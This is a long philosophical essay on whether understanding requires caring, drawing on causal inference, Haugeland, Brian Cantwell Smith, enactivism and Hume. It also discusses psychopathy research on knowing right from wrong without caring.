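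Later models answer the same message sensibly, so the example has not held up well as a forecast about language models. A good explanation is that the octopus learned only from two people chatting, while language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who had dealt with bears, sticks and much else. That text may capture enough about how things relate for a learner to work out advice that nobody has given before. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts, which a learner might recover from text. Bender and Koller can still say that a system that gives helpful advice about bears has never connected the word "bear" with a bear. But that objection assumes that understanding a word requires a certain causal history, and they can no longer support this assumption by pointing to bad advice.

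### What records leave open

A more secure argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal question, rather than from intuitions about rooms or octopuses. A forecaster who has only watched a system can try to say what she will see next. It is harder to say what will happen if someone intervenes, and harder still to say what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost all causal systems, complete information about one level does not determine the answers at the next. "Almost all" means that if someone picked the numbers describing a system at random from a continuous range, the chance of getting an exception would be zero.

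The barometer shows how this happens. Suppose that over 400 days the needle is low on 100, and that storms follow on 80 of these. On the other 300 days there are 30 storms. The needle is thus low on 25% of days, storms follow 80% of those days and 10% of the others, and the overall rate is

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.275, or 27.5%.

With enough such days, a learner can predict storms as well as the needle allows. It will give an 80% chance of a storm when the needle is low and a 10% chance otherwise.

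Now someone forces the needle down every morning. If air pressure drives both the needle and the storms, this doesn't change the weather, and storms still come on 27.5% of days. If the needle itself caused storms, they would come on 80% of days. People know the second possibility is absurd only because they know something about barometers that is not in the records. Either possibility would have produced the same 400 days of records. A learner that has only these records and no other assumptions has no basis for choosing between them, and another million days of the same kind would not help.

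Experiments would settle that question but leave others open, such as whether a particular storm would have happened if the needle had been high. Suppose the needle did cause storms, and an experimenter found that forcing it down gave storms on 80% of days and forcing it up gave them on 10%. Suppose also that the needle was low yesterday morning and a storm followed. If one day in ten is stormy wherever the needle is, and a low needle adds storms on another seven in ten, the probability that there would have been a storm with a high needle is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. If the days that would be stormy with a high needle would all be calm with a low one, the probability is zero. Both cases fit the experimenter's figures.

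The barometer example therefore shows that accuracy on similar data doesn't guarantee understanding, if understanding includes knowing what depends on what. It doesn't contradict the theorems of Richens and his colleagues, because those theorems assume agents that can already cope with interventions or reach many goals.

The result is also limited in scope. A researcher who knows part of the causal structure can often work out the effect of an intervention from observations. For example, if the needle was stuck on some of the recorded days, and storms on those days followed the pressure rather than the needle, she has good reason to think that moving the needle will not affect the weather. Records can also include interventions. A language model's training text contains reports of experiments, instructions, and accounts of repairs that worked or didn't. The theorem does not settle whether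 networks learn causal structure from such data, so experiments are needed to find out.

### When a correct world model is not enough

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a system that gets the causes right may not understand what it models. They consider world models that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and argue that understanding does not consist in having such a model. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

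Gupta and Pruthi's first example is a computer made of dominoes, which they take from Douglas Hofstadter. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so signals can travel along chains, split, join and go round in loops. To test whether a number is prime, someone sets up that many dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. A signal then runs down a "divisor stretch" if the network finds a divisor, or a "prime stretch" if it finds none. With 641 as the input, a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls. In a world model that tracks every domino, the explanation is that none of its neighbours fell, and this can be continued in the same way back to the first domino. Gupta and Pruthi think this misses the explanation that matters, which is that 641 is prime.

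The domino tracker's predictions would not distinguish it from someone who knows what the machine is for. If asked what would have happened with 642, the tracker can work through the whole cascade and find that a signal reaches the divisor stretch, while the person only needs to notice that 642 is even. Both answer correctly, so an ability theorist who wants to tell them apart has to look at something else, such as how much work the answer took or whether the ability carries over to a prime-tester built from different parts.

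Gupta and Pruthi's second example is mathematical proof. They quote Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order, and that until they do, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Don Zagier's one-sentence proof from 1990 is an extreme case. It shows that any prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares.

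Zagier's proof that every prime p one more than a multiple of 4 is a sum of two squares uses the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = p. For p = 13 there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a complicated rule that pairs off the triples and always leaves exactly one unpaired, so the number of triples is odd. He then pairs them by swapping y and z, which must also leave at least one unpaired because the number is odd. An unpaired triple has y = z, so p = x² + (2y)². For 13 it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2². Readers can check that the complicated rule works without knowing why Zagier chose it or why anyone would think of these triples. Gupta and Pruthi say that a world model of the proof could likewise verify each transition from one line to the next, but couldn't pick out the crucial step or explain the strategy.

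Their last example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump inwards. A system could simulate the jumps accurately without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that understanding a theory includes knowing the problem it was meant to solve. This example is less convincing than the others because it concerns understanding Bohr's theory rather than atoms. A chemist might understand hydrogen very well and know nothing about the difficulties physicists faced in 1913.

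Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a richer world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They answer that if states may contain anything, no failure of understanding could ever count against the world-model account, and the explanation would come entirely from whatever someone had put into the states. This seems right about states added afterwards to save the account. But a state can also be a hypothesis about a particular system. If researchers found an internal signal for primality, and switching it changed the system's predictions about the dominoes accordingly, they would have evidence that the system represents primality. If they looked and found no such signal, that would count against the hypothesis. The examples therefore make a good case against equating understanding with tracking physical objects, but a weaker one against model-based accounts in general.

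### What scientists learn from models they cannot follow

Whether a model understands its domain is a separate question from whether it helps scientists understand that domain. For example, a network might represent the brain very well, but in a form that no neuroscientist can interpret.

*Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) describes roughly this situation. One of its two cases is the decoder, a program that moves a cursor or robotic arm using recordings from the motor cortex, a brain region that controls movement. A method from 1986 gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds the directions up, weighted by how fast the neurons fire. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at 40 pulses per second and one that prefers "left" fires at 10, the predicted movement is downwards and about 14° to the left. One can see without calculating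 that if the second neuron fired faster, the predicted movement would turn further left.

The method makes a false assumption about how firing varies with direction and wrongly assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread, yet it worked surprisingly well. Later decoders smoothed the signal by combining it with an estimate of where the movement was heading. Recurrent neural networks were then faster and more accurate, and they worked better when the neurons changed from day to day. But the people who build them can't describe even roughly how firing relates to movement.

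Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in vision. Early models, which add up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's field of view, predict responses to dots and bars but fail on photographs. Neural networks predict responses to both. One network trained only on responses to flickering noise, like the static on an untuned television, also made fairly good predictions for natural scenes, so its success was not limited to data like those it had learned from.

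Chirimuuta judges the models by the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. By this standard, the inaccurate old models are intelligible and the accurate networks are not. She doubts that better tools for looking inside networks will remove this trade-off. Even if someone wrote out the complete function that a network had learned, it would have too many interacting terms for a person to grasp. She also does not accept some neuroscientists' proposal to redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control. The networks predict what a neuron will do, but they do not explain why it computes this function rather than another.

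She also concludes that understanding doesn't require true representations, since the models that provide it are the false ones. Her argument is strongest for systems as complicated as the brain, and she says that some models elsewhere in science, such as the formula for falling objects in a vacuum, are both accurate and intelligible.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks that worries like Chirimuuta's misidentify the obstacle to understanding. Her main concern is deep neural networks, but she starts with a simpler case, Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two types of coin occupy squares on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. This rule represents only a mild preference for similar neighbours, yet after enough moves the board is segregated. The model is fully transparent,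 but on its own it shows only that mild preferences could produce segregation, not that they did so in any real city. To show that, researchers needed evidence about real people's preferences, and they obtained some only many years later. If the evidence had shown that institutional racism caused all real segregation, the model would have explained none of it.

Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that this, rather than complexity or opacity, is the main reason models fail to provide understanding. She also points out that scientists routinely ignore how a model works in detail. They can use Schelling's model to think about segregation without knowing whether it ran on a computer or a chessboard, or why a particular coin moved when it did. Doctors might likewise learn from a network that predicts schizophrenia or severe diabetes from medical records, even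 without following its calculations, if independent evidence connected what the network relies on with the causes of the disease.

But users of Schelling's model ignore only unimportant details. They know the mechanism it proposes, which is how researchers knew to look for evidence about preferences. With an opaque network, the proposed mechanism may itself be hidden, which would make it hard to gather evidence linking it to the phenomenon being modeled.

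In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) raises a similar difficulty. He asks when a scientist who has only trained a network and read off its prediction understands why the predicted event happens. He says she needs a correct explanation that she can accept with good reason and use in her own reasoning. He considers networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to predict the weather with almost no meteorological knowledge built in. An ensemble of 32 of them did only slightly worse than a leading conventional model. Beisbart reconstructs such a prediction as an argument. Its premises are the current temperatures and pressures and the claim that later values depend on present ones in the way the network calculates, and its conclusion is tomorrow's values.

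The middle premise may be true, and a good record of predictions supports it. But it is not a recognisable law, and it includes no causes or mechanism. If someone could analyse the network, the premise might or might not break down into laws. The programmers of a conventional simulation, by contrast, put the laws of fluid motion into it, so they know that its predictions follow from those laws. Beisbart compares a scientist who trusts that the network contains an explanation to someone who doesn't know where the party is but trusts that Berta does.

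Researchers have sometimes found an explanation inside a network. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built the network around forces between pairs of bodies and assumed Newton's second and third laws, so Beisbart describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out". He agrees with Sullivan that scientists can learn about the world by investigating with networks, and denies only that a network's successful prediction gives them an explanation by itself.

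The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares the present with the centuries when astronomers predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. It argues that a short theory is worth having because people can apply it to new domains, as they did with Newton's law of gravity, which covers orbits, falling apples and tides. The article goes too far in adding that accuracy barely improved when Newton's theory replaced the circles, since Kepler's ellipses had by then made planetary tables much more accurate.

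Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, are less sure that the loss would be practical. They imagine a science of "naked prediction", which predicts outputs from inputs without describing what exists. Interpretable theories are easier to use and also specify what is possible and what is necessary, but a defender of naked prediction can reply in each case that a good enough algorithm would give the same forecasts. The Hookers suspect an exception in systems where a tiny difference can change the whole pattern of behaviour, because computers have to round numbers. Otherwise, they defend interpretable theories mainly because people want to know what kind of world they live in.

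They also imagine Newton with a learning algorithm in place of his law. The algorithm might predict the planets' motions from numerical relations that would fill hundreds of pages and that no human could interpret. They then imagine a Martian who claims to think with those pages quite comfortably. If the Martian is right, whether the pages are intelligible depends on the reader, and Chirimuuta's trade-off reflects the limits of human scientists as well as the complexity of the brain.

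## The view that understanding requires having something at stake

Gupta and Pruthi think a predictor can fail to understand a domain because of what its model leaves out. Some philosophers think no addition to the model would help, because nothing can understand a domain unless something matters to it. They disagree about what has to matter. John Haugeland says it is who one is, Brian Cantwell Smith says it is whether one has got the world right, and Hans Jonas and his successors say it is staying alive. A system could meet one of these conditions and not the others, so each argument has to be assessed separately.

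### Haugeland on what it takes to read

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), Haugeland asked what a computer would need in order to follow ordinary English. The practical test he suggested, quoted in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, was that a candidate understands a text if the text enables it to answer the same questions that the text would enable competent people to answer. He then described four kinds of holism, or ways in which making sense of a part depends on a larger whole.

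Holism of intentional interpretation concerns whether behaviour makes sense at all. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, explains it with Haugeland's example of a strange device that may or may not be playing chess. Someone has to identify its outputs, translate them into moves, and let a sceptic play against it. The sceptic can read an output as a queen move only if that move is legal and plausible in the position reached by reading earlier outputs the same way, so no single output shows that the device has moved its queen.

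Common-sense holism concerns the background knowledge needed to understand a sentence. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", "it" could grammatically refer to either the raincoat or the bathtub. Readers choose the raincoat because they know why people put wet coats in bathtubs. Any piece of everyday knowledge might matter for understanding the next sentence, and nobody can say in advance which.

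Situation holism concerns the state of affairs that a whole passage describes. Haugeland tells of Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then suddenly comes loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. Readers have to infer that Khoja has mistaken a reflection for the moon, and those who miss this will not follow the ending.

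Existential holism depends on the reader rather than the text. A friend of Haugeland's had a pet rat that ran up the leg of her jeans when a dog frightened it. Any movement might have crushed the rat, so she sheepishly lowered her jeans in public and took it out. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest simplicity, stupidity or bashfulness, and Haugeland argued that only a translator who appreciated her embarrassment could choose correctly. In another story, Lucifer explains why he was expelled from heaven. He has his friend Ralph praise him for hours, until Ralph gets bored and suggests taking turns. "That's all I said," Lucifer sighs. The joke is that he presents an enormous betrayal as a small slip, and Haugeland thought that readers recognise the trick because they have felt guilt themselves.

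Haugeland argued that following such stories requires an appreciation of embarrassment, guilt and pride, and that to appreciate these a being must have a sense of itself that matters to it and that events can damage. He thought computers lacked such a sense, at least "at present". He added that the problem extends beyond literature, because ordinary conversation is full of the same concerns. He wrote that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn", and concluded that they do not understand ordinary language.

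The weak point in Haugeland's argument is his claim that appreciating embarrassment requires being susceptible to it. A translator who had never felt ashamed might know from novels that people hate to undress in public, and so correctly choose the German word for bashful. Haugeland needs to show that she would still get some part of the story wrong, or explain why getting everything right is not enough for understanding.

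### Lemelin and Winograd on caring today

Lemelin takes the latter course. He grants that language models now handle the chess, raincoat and detective-story kinds of problem, often about as well as people do, and he sees no sign of a limit in principle on what they can produce. But he rejects the "additive" picture, on which the models already have most of understanding and only lack a sense of self. He contrasts it with a "transformative" picture, on which caring changes every other capacity. The terms come from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason makes human perception a different capacity, rather than being added to an animal kind of perception.

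To support this, Lemelin turns to Martin Heidegger, who called the basic structure of human existence "care". People find themselves in circumstances they did not choose, are absorbed in present tasks, and act in light of what they might become. Lemelin matches these aspects to Haugeland's holisms. Common sense draws on an inherited past, fixed rules such as those of chess belong to the present, and grasping a situation involves anticipating what may come. Each depends on the others, just as a reader needs the parts of a text to grasp the whole and some idea of the whole to interpret the parts. A designer therefore cannot produce understanding by adding them one at a time.

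Lemelin also explains "giving a damn" as the ability to take responsibility. A biologist who studies cell division checks results that don't replicate, because what she gets right or wrong is part of who she is. She must also be ready to find that the whole framework of her field has failed, which would end her identity as a scientist. This possible collapse is what Lemelin, following Haugeland and Heidegger, means by "death", and he says explicitly that biological self-preservation is not what is at stake. Because language models do not face this possibility, he thinks they have no world, and no things in it to understand.

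That conclusion is hard to assess. A functionalist will reply that birds and aeroplanes both fly, though in different ways, and Lemelin needs a reason to treat understanding differently. Dr Decode could look inside the table and the formula for what made them different, but for Lemelin caring is a way of being rather than a component, so it is unclear what anyone should look for.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist whose early work was on programs that handle language, makes a more modest claim. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Caring Grace*, reproduced by More Dark Than Shark, he writes that care "is not a form of intelligence" but a foundation of human meaning. He says that Haugeland's complaint is as true of language models as it was of older programs. He compares such systems to a bureaucracy, which deliberately excludes care for the person's life. A clerk there may say that he understands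 your concern but that the rules leave him no choice.

But the clerk may well understand the concern perfectly. He lacks the permission or the will to act on it. In the slides for his talk *What's up with AI* (2025), Winograd lists ten supposed differences between humans and computers, including intelligence and understanding, and then adds care as a further item. If care is separate from understanding, its absence is a good reason not to leave certain decisions to machines, but it does not show that machines fail to understand.

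### Smith on answering to the world

Brian Cantwell Smith borrowed Haugeland's phrase but required a different kind of caring. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), he divides intelligence into reckoning and judgment. A reckoning system manipulates representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but the system does not grasp what they are about. Smith defines judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

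Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes Smith's example of a computer that is about to copy a file to a USB stick when a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file onto the wrong stick. Smith's complaint is that the computer has no way to distinguish the particular stick its user meant from "whatever is in the drive", so the copy is a mistake only to the user.

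Smith generalises this. He argues that to represent an object, and not just respond to a signal, a system must be able to get the object wrong. For this to be an error by the system's own standards, the system must distinguish how it represents things from how they are, and must revise its representations to fit the world when the two conflict. Smith adds that it will do so only if it cares about the difference. In a passage Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Smith writes, "that difference must matter, to it". He concludes that systems that do not care can reckon but not judge.

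Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* describes what is missing as "skin in the game", but this phrase could mislead by suggesting personal gain. A judge with a financial stake in a verdict should step down, and judgment in Smith's sense is dispassionate about who wins while committed to the truth about what happened. Suppose a clerk records one of a weather forecaster's misses as a hit, which raises the forecaster's bonus. If she cares only about the bonus, she will keep quiet, but if she answers to the world in Smith's sense, she will want the record corrected even though she loses money.

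One objection is that a machine might do everything Smith asks for without caring. A programmer could make the computer check the stick's serial number. Smith could answer that a number is only another description, which the trickster could copy, but a perfect replica would fool the user too. A more capable system might keep track of individual objects, look for signs that its records were wrong, repeat doubtful measurements and withdraw its earlier claims. Smith could say that it does these things only because its designers made it do them, but evolution and upbringing also made people care about truth. He would still have to explain what caring adds to a broad and reliable enough tendency to check and correct oneself.

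He doesn't give a precise answer. Drossbucket finds the idea of tracking absent objects fairly specific, but complains that elsewhere "judgment" covers wisdom, prudence and even virtue, and that it is hard to tell a detailed proposal from a sketch. The term's breadth also makes the argument easier to resist, because a person can know that a stick is not hers and still be imprudent or unjust.

### The argument from life

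In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas started from metabolism, pointing out that an organism exists only by continually exchanging matter with its surroundings. A stone can persist without doing anything, but an animal that stops taking in food and oxygen soon dies. Because an organism has to keep itself alive, some events are good or bad for it whether or not anyone else cares about them.

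Evan Thompson developed this into an account of meaning in *Mind in Life* (2007). Sugar has a chemical structure of its own, but it is food only in relation to an organism such as a bacterium, which swims towards higher concentrations and stays alive by doing so. Thompson calls this activity sense-making, and holds that minds are elaborate forms of it. If things have meaning only for a being that must keep itself going, then nothing has meaning for the thermostat that counted as a good regulator, since it would last just as long in a cold room. The same is true of present computers if they need not keep themselves going either.

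Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone cannot explain how things go better or worse for an organism while it is alive, because an organism either produces itself or has died. He added adaptivity, which is an organism's ability to monitor its own condition and act before it reaches the limit of what it can survive. For example, a cell that has 60 units of stored energy, burns 3 units a minute and absorbs 2 will run out in an hour if it stays where it is. A cell that only rebuilds its parts will carry on until the store is empty. An adaptive cell detects the fall and moves to a spot where it can absorb 4 units a minute, so the first spot is already worse for it long before staying there would be fatal.

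This explains how something can matter to a very simple creature, but it is much less clear that it explains understanding. A bacterium's survival depends on what it does, yet it understands no chemistry. People also understand many things that make no difference to their survival, such as why 641 is prime. A patient whom nurses feed through a tube may follow the news as well as anyone, even though her understanding of it does not help keep her alive. Thompson and Di Paolo can reply that her body is still a self-maintaining system, and that human concerns with truth or reputation grow out of more basic ones. That may be how such concerns arose, but it does not rule out that a being with a different origin could have them, or could understand without them.

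In *Generating Meaning*, Pezzulo and colleagues (2023) offer a version of this view that focuses more on learning. They describe the brain as a model that predicts the consequences of an animal's actions, including their effects on its body. An infant who reaches for a bottle learns at the same time how it moves when she pulls it, how heavy it is and how it affects her hunger. She later connects words to what she has learned this way. A language model takes in text without acting on what the text describes, so they think it lacks the foundation for genuine understanding. They do not rule out understanding in artificial systems that learn by acting.

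Acting and having needs affect learning in different ways. Acting lets a learner test its model by changing things. That is a strong reason to expect active learners to predict better under intervention, but it would apply equally to a curious robot with no needs. Need explains why an animal attends to bottles rather than to the countless other things it might learn about. Researchers have built networks with simulated needs, which may help to separate these two influences on accuracy.

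### What language models have done to the argument

Haugeland and Hubert Dreyfus both wrote as if a machine that was indifferent, or that lacked a human body and way of life, would perform noticeably worse. Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday skill rests on tacit knowledge that nobody can write down as rules. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, he observed that computers did best at logic, which people had thought uniquely human, and badly at pattern recognition and language. Language models have since reversed much of this. Lemelin judges that they also meet Haugeland's own test, and they do well at tasks like choosing a German word for "sheepish". Evgeny Morozov writes in Boston Review (2024) that the position of those who listed reasons why AI would never succeed "seems in crisis".

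Dreyfus's defenders can say that he was attacking programs made of explicit rules, which did fail at common sense. Networks succeeded by picking up regularities that nobody had written down, which fits his view of skill quite well. But Dreyfus also considered networks in the 1992 edition of his book. He thought a network would need to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body, to generalise from its own experience as people do. Language models do not share these, yet they generalise widely from text, which is evidence against him even if they still generalise worse than people.

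A better reply is that language models rely on other people's stakes, because their training text was written by people who were embarrassed, hungry or afraid, and it reflects what mattered to them. Mitchell, a computer scientist, says the models receive the world "on a silver platter" in the form of human writing. She thinks they cannot reliably deal with anything outside that writing, and that when they talk about beliefs and desires, there is no self behind the talk that has anything at stake.

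This reply may be correct about where the competence came from, but it implies that a predictor needs no stake of its own. A domain full of human concerns needs participants who care and a record of what they did, and an indifferent system can learn from that record. The reply also implies that indifferent systems will do much worse than people in situations unlike any that people have written about. If that gap closed, the appeal to borrowed concern would be much weaker.

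Lemelin's argument does not depend on any such gap, because he thinks correct output is not the same as understanding. The success of language models therefore does not refute him, but he can no longer cite the evidence that made Haugeland's argument persuasive in 1979, when computers did misinterpret sentences like Haugeland's example about a raincoat.

### Whether the view is true by definition

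A critic may suspect that no performance could count against the view. Sloman argues in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) that disputes over whether machines really understand are "mere definitional matters". If "understanding" includes caring, an indifferent machine cannot understand, by definition, however well it performs.

The history of the subject adds to the suspicion. In *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Larry Hauser notes the irony that traditional arguments denied minds to animals because they lacked abilities such as mathematical calculation. Machines now have those abilities, but some arguments deny them minds because they lack emotion and perception, which people share with animals. Changing the standard each time something unwelcome meets it would protect a conclusion. Haugeland, however, made caring a requirement in 1979, when computers lacked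 even common sense, so he did not invent it to exclude language models.

Lemelin would also say that he is describing what makes understanding possible, not recommending a use of the word. He cites a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide as one example of what indifference can lead to. Smith feared that people would use reckoning systems where a situation calls for judgment. These replies help the view because they suggest that caring makes a practical difference. But if harmful conduct is evidence of indifference, then consistently good conduct in similar cases must be evidence either that the system cares or that caring was not needed.

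Finding out which requires a way to tell whether a system cares without already assuming whether it understands. A first test for Smith's kind of caring might be whether the system will correct an error to its own disadvantage when nobody would otherwise notice. Understanding could be tested separately, with Woodward's "what if" questions. If a system answered those questions very well in unfamiliar situations but showed no sign of caring in any other situations, that would count against Smith's claim, unless he relied on the definition.

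The argument from life gives a clearer test for having a stake, because researchers can check whether a system must act to keep itself going. If a machine had no such need and still coped with new situations as well as animals do, that would count against the claim that need is the practical source of understanding. The claim that nothing has meaning for the machine would be unaffected, because Jonas and Thompson define meaning by what is good or bad for a living being. A person might be a more convincing counterexample to Haugeland's argument than a machine, and some people do seem to know what matters to others, and why, without being moved by it.

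## The view that one can understand and not care

David Hume's account of motivation explains how someone can understand a thing and not care about it. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher held that people learn by reasoning what is true and how to get what they want, but that only a passion, meaning any desire, aversion or feeling that moves someone, can make them act. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", he wrote. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021) introduces the idea with a person who is offered a cake she knows is unhealthy. On Hume's view, her desire for cake conflicts with her desire for health, rather than with her reason, as most people would say. If she did not care about her health at all, she could know everything about sugar and heart disease and still have no motive to refuse.

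Hume's modern followers hold that a belief alone never motivates anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), perhaps their most sophisticated argument compares how beliefs and desires relate to the facts. Someone who believes it is raining should drop the belief if the sky is clear, but someone who wants rain can go on wanting it through a drought. Beliefs have to fit the world, while the point of a desire is to get the world to fit it, and it is hard to see how one mental state could do both.

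John McDowell and Margaret Little reject this view because they think the way a virtuous person sees a situation is enough to move her. On their account, a man who sees a lost child and feels no pull to help has not fully grasped what he sees. Little replies to the argument about fit by saying that the belief and the desire can have different objects. The virtuous person believes that someone ought to help the child, and wants the child to get help.

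On Hume's view, someone could understand a domain however well without caring about it, whereas McDowell would take that indifference as a sign that the person had missed something. Haugeland thought something similar about embarrassment and guilt.

### The amoralist

Philosophers debate whether someone can understand morality without caring about it by imagining an amoralist, who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but is not at all moved to avoid it, even though he is neither depressed nor weak-willed. David Brink argued in 1989 that such a person is possible because we can imagine him without contradiction. Brink thinks moral judgments usually motivate people because most people have some sympathy for others, which may be a deep fact about human beings but could have been otherwise.

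Michael Smith (not Brian Cantwell Smith) replied in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the amoralist does not really make moral judgments. On Smith's account, the amoralist calls acts "wrong" only in inverted commas, a phrase from R. M. Hare, and means roughly that other people call them wrong. An unrepentant criminal does this when he tells the judge, in the hope of a shorter sentence, that he knows what he did was wrong. Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a device that lets her name the colours of things as reliably as sighted people do. Her accuracy does not settle whether she has mastered colour words, because some philosophers think mastery requires the right visual experience. Smith argues that the same is true of the amoralist's accuracy with the word "wrong".

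Michael Smith also argues for his view from what happens when people change their minds. Suppose Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. Everyone would expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks the nature of moral judgment explains this best. Brink's side has to add a separate desire, which Smith thinks could only be a general desire to do whatever is right. He calls that a fetish, because good people care directly about their friends and about justice. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that a person can have both kinds of concern, and that a desire to be moral may first lead her to help someone she then comes to care about directly.

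A harder case for Michael Smith is a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor. She decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation, but she still believes she ought to help. She clearly knows what "ought" means, and nothing suggests that she is insincere or ill. Some philosophers on Smith's side have therefore weakened the connection they require between moral judgment and motivation. They count her judgment as moral because her own earlier judgments motivated her, or because such judgments motivate people in her community. The community version allows for one amoralist, but not a whole society of them. It is similar to the suggestion that language models rely on other people's stakes.

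This dispute matters less than it may seem to the question of whether people can understand what they do not care about. A man who uses "wrong" only in inverted commas may know exactly which acts others condemn, how strongly, and which excuses they will accept. Michael Smith can grant this and deny only that the man judges anything to be wrong. Legal philosophers call claims made from a point of view the speaker does not share "detached statements". The amoralist would be more of a problem for Hume's side if not caring about others led people to make mistakes, for instance about which unfamiliar acts were wrong. Psychologists have looked for such mistakes in people with psychopathic traits.

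### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which they score out of 40 from interviews and records.

In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals with ten other patients. He described moral transgressions, such as one child hitting another, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. He asked whether each was wrong, how serious it was, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong and talking would not. The psychopathic patients did not make this distinction, and they mentioned victims' welfare less often when explaining their answers.

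Blair's sample was very small. He had expected the psychopathic patients to treat hitting as a mere breach of a rule, but instead they treated talking in class as wrong even with the teacher's permission. One explanation is that patients who hoped for release wanted to appear to take every rule seriously. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they knew.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the test to prevent this. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), they had 109 prisoners sort a mixed list of acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so nobody could look good by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, although IQ and some of the component traits did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally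 wrong. Their caution is justified, because a study of 109 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.27 or larger, so this one could have missed a modest deficit.

The new format also changed what the test measures. A prisoner who sorts the acts as other people would has shown that he knows their standards, which he could do without accepting them. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, makes a more basic objection to both forms of the test, which is that they assume moral rules are especially serious, hold whatever an authority permits, and are justified by the welfare of victims. These features often do not occur together. Pinching someone hurts, but it is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour, and boxers can waive their right not to be punched. If Levy is right, the test did not measure moral understanding, either when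 Blair's patients failed it or when the later prisoners passed it.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In seven dilemmas the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal harms, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

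This study cannot support the confident claim in its title. With groups of 14 and 35, it could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. In eight of the eleven personal dilemmas that involved harming one person to benefit others, the psychopathic offenders approved of the harm more often than the other groups did. In four of those eight, the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?", which measures what someone would choose rather than what he thinks is permissible.

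The reported scores are also inconsistent. Everyone in the psychopathic group should have scored at least 26 on the checklist, but the paper gives a mean of 27.08 and a standard deviation of 8.61. With that mean, a minimum of 26 and a maximum of 40, the standard deviation could not be much more than 4. The error may come only from how someone entered two missing scores. Harvard also found in 2010 that Marc Hauser, the senior author, had committed misconduct in other research. That does not show that this study is flawed, but it is another reason to look for independent support.

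In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for several, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the idea of knowing and not caring better than the results of Cima and colleagues, who found no difference in what people said they would do. However, few of the students can have been clinical psychopaths. In a later study of offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both*, total psychopathy scores had no meaningful association with moral decisions, while the component traits had contrasting ones, so a single score can hide differences that partly cancel out.

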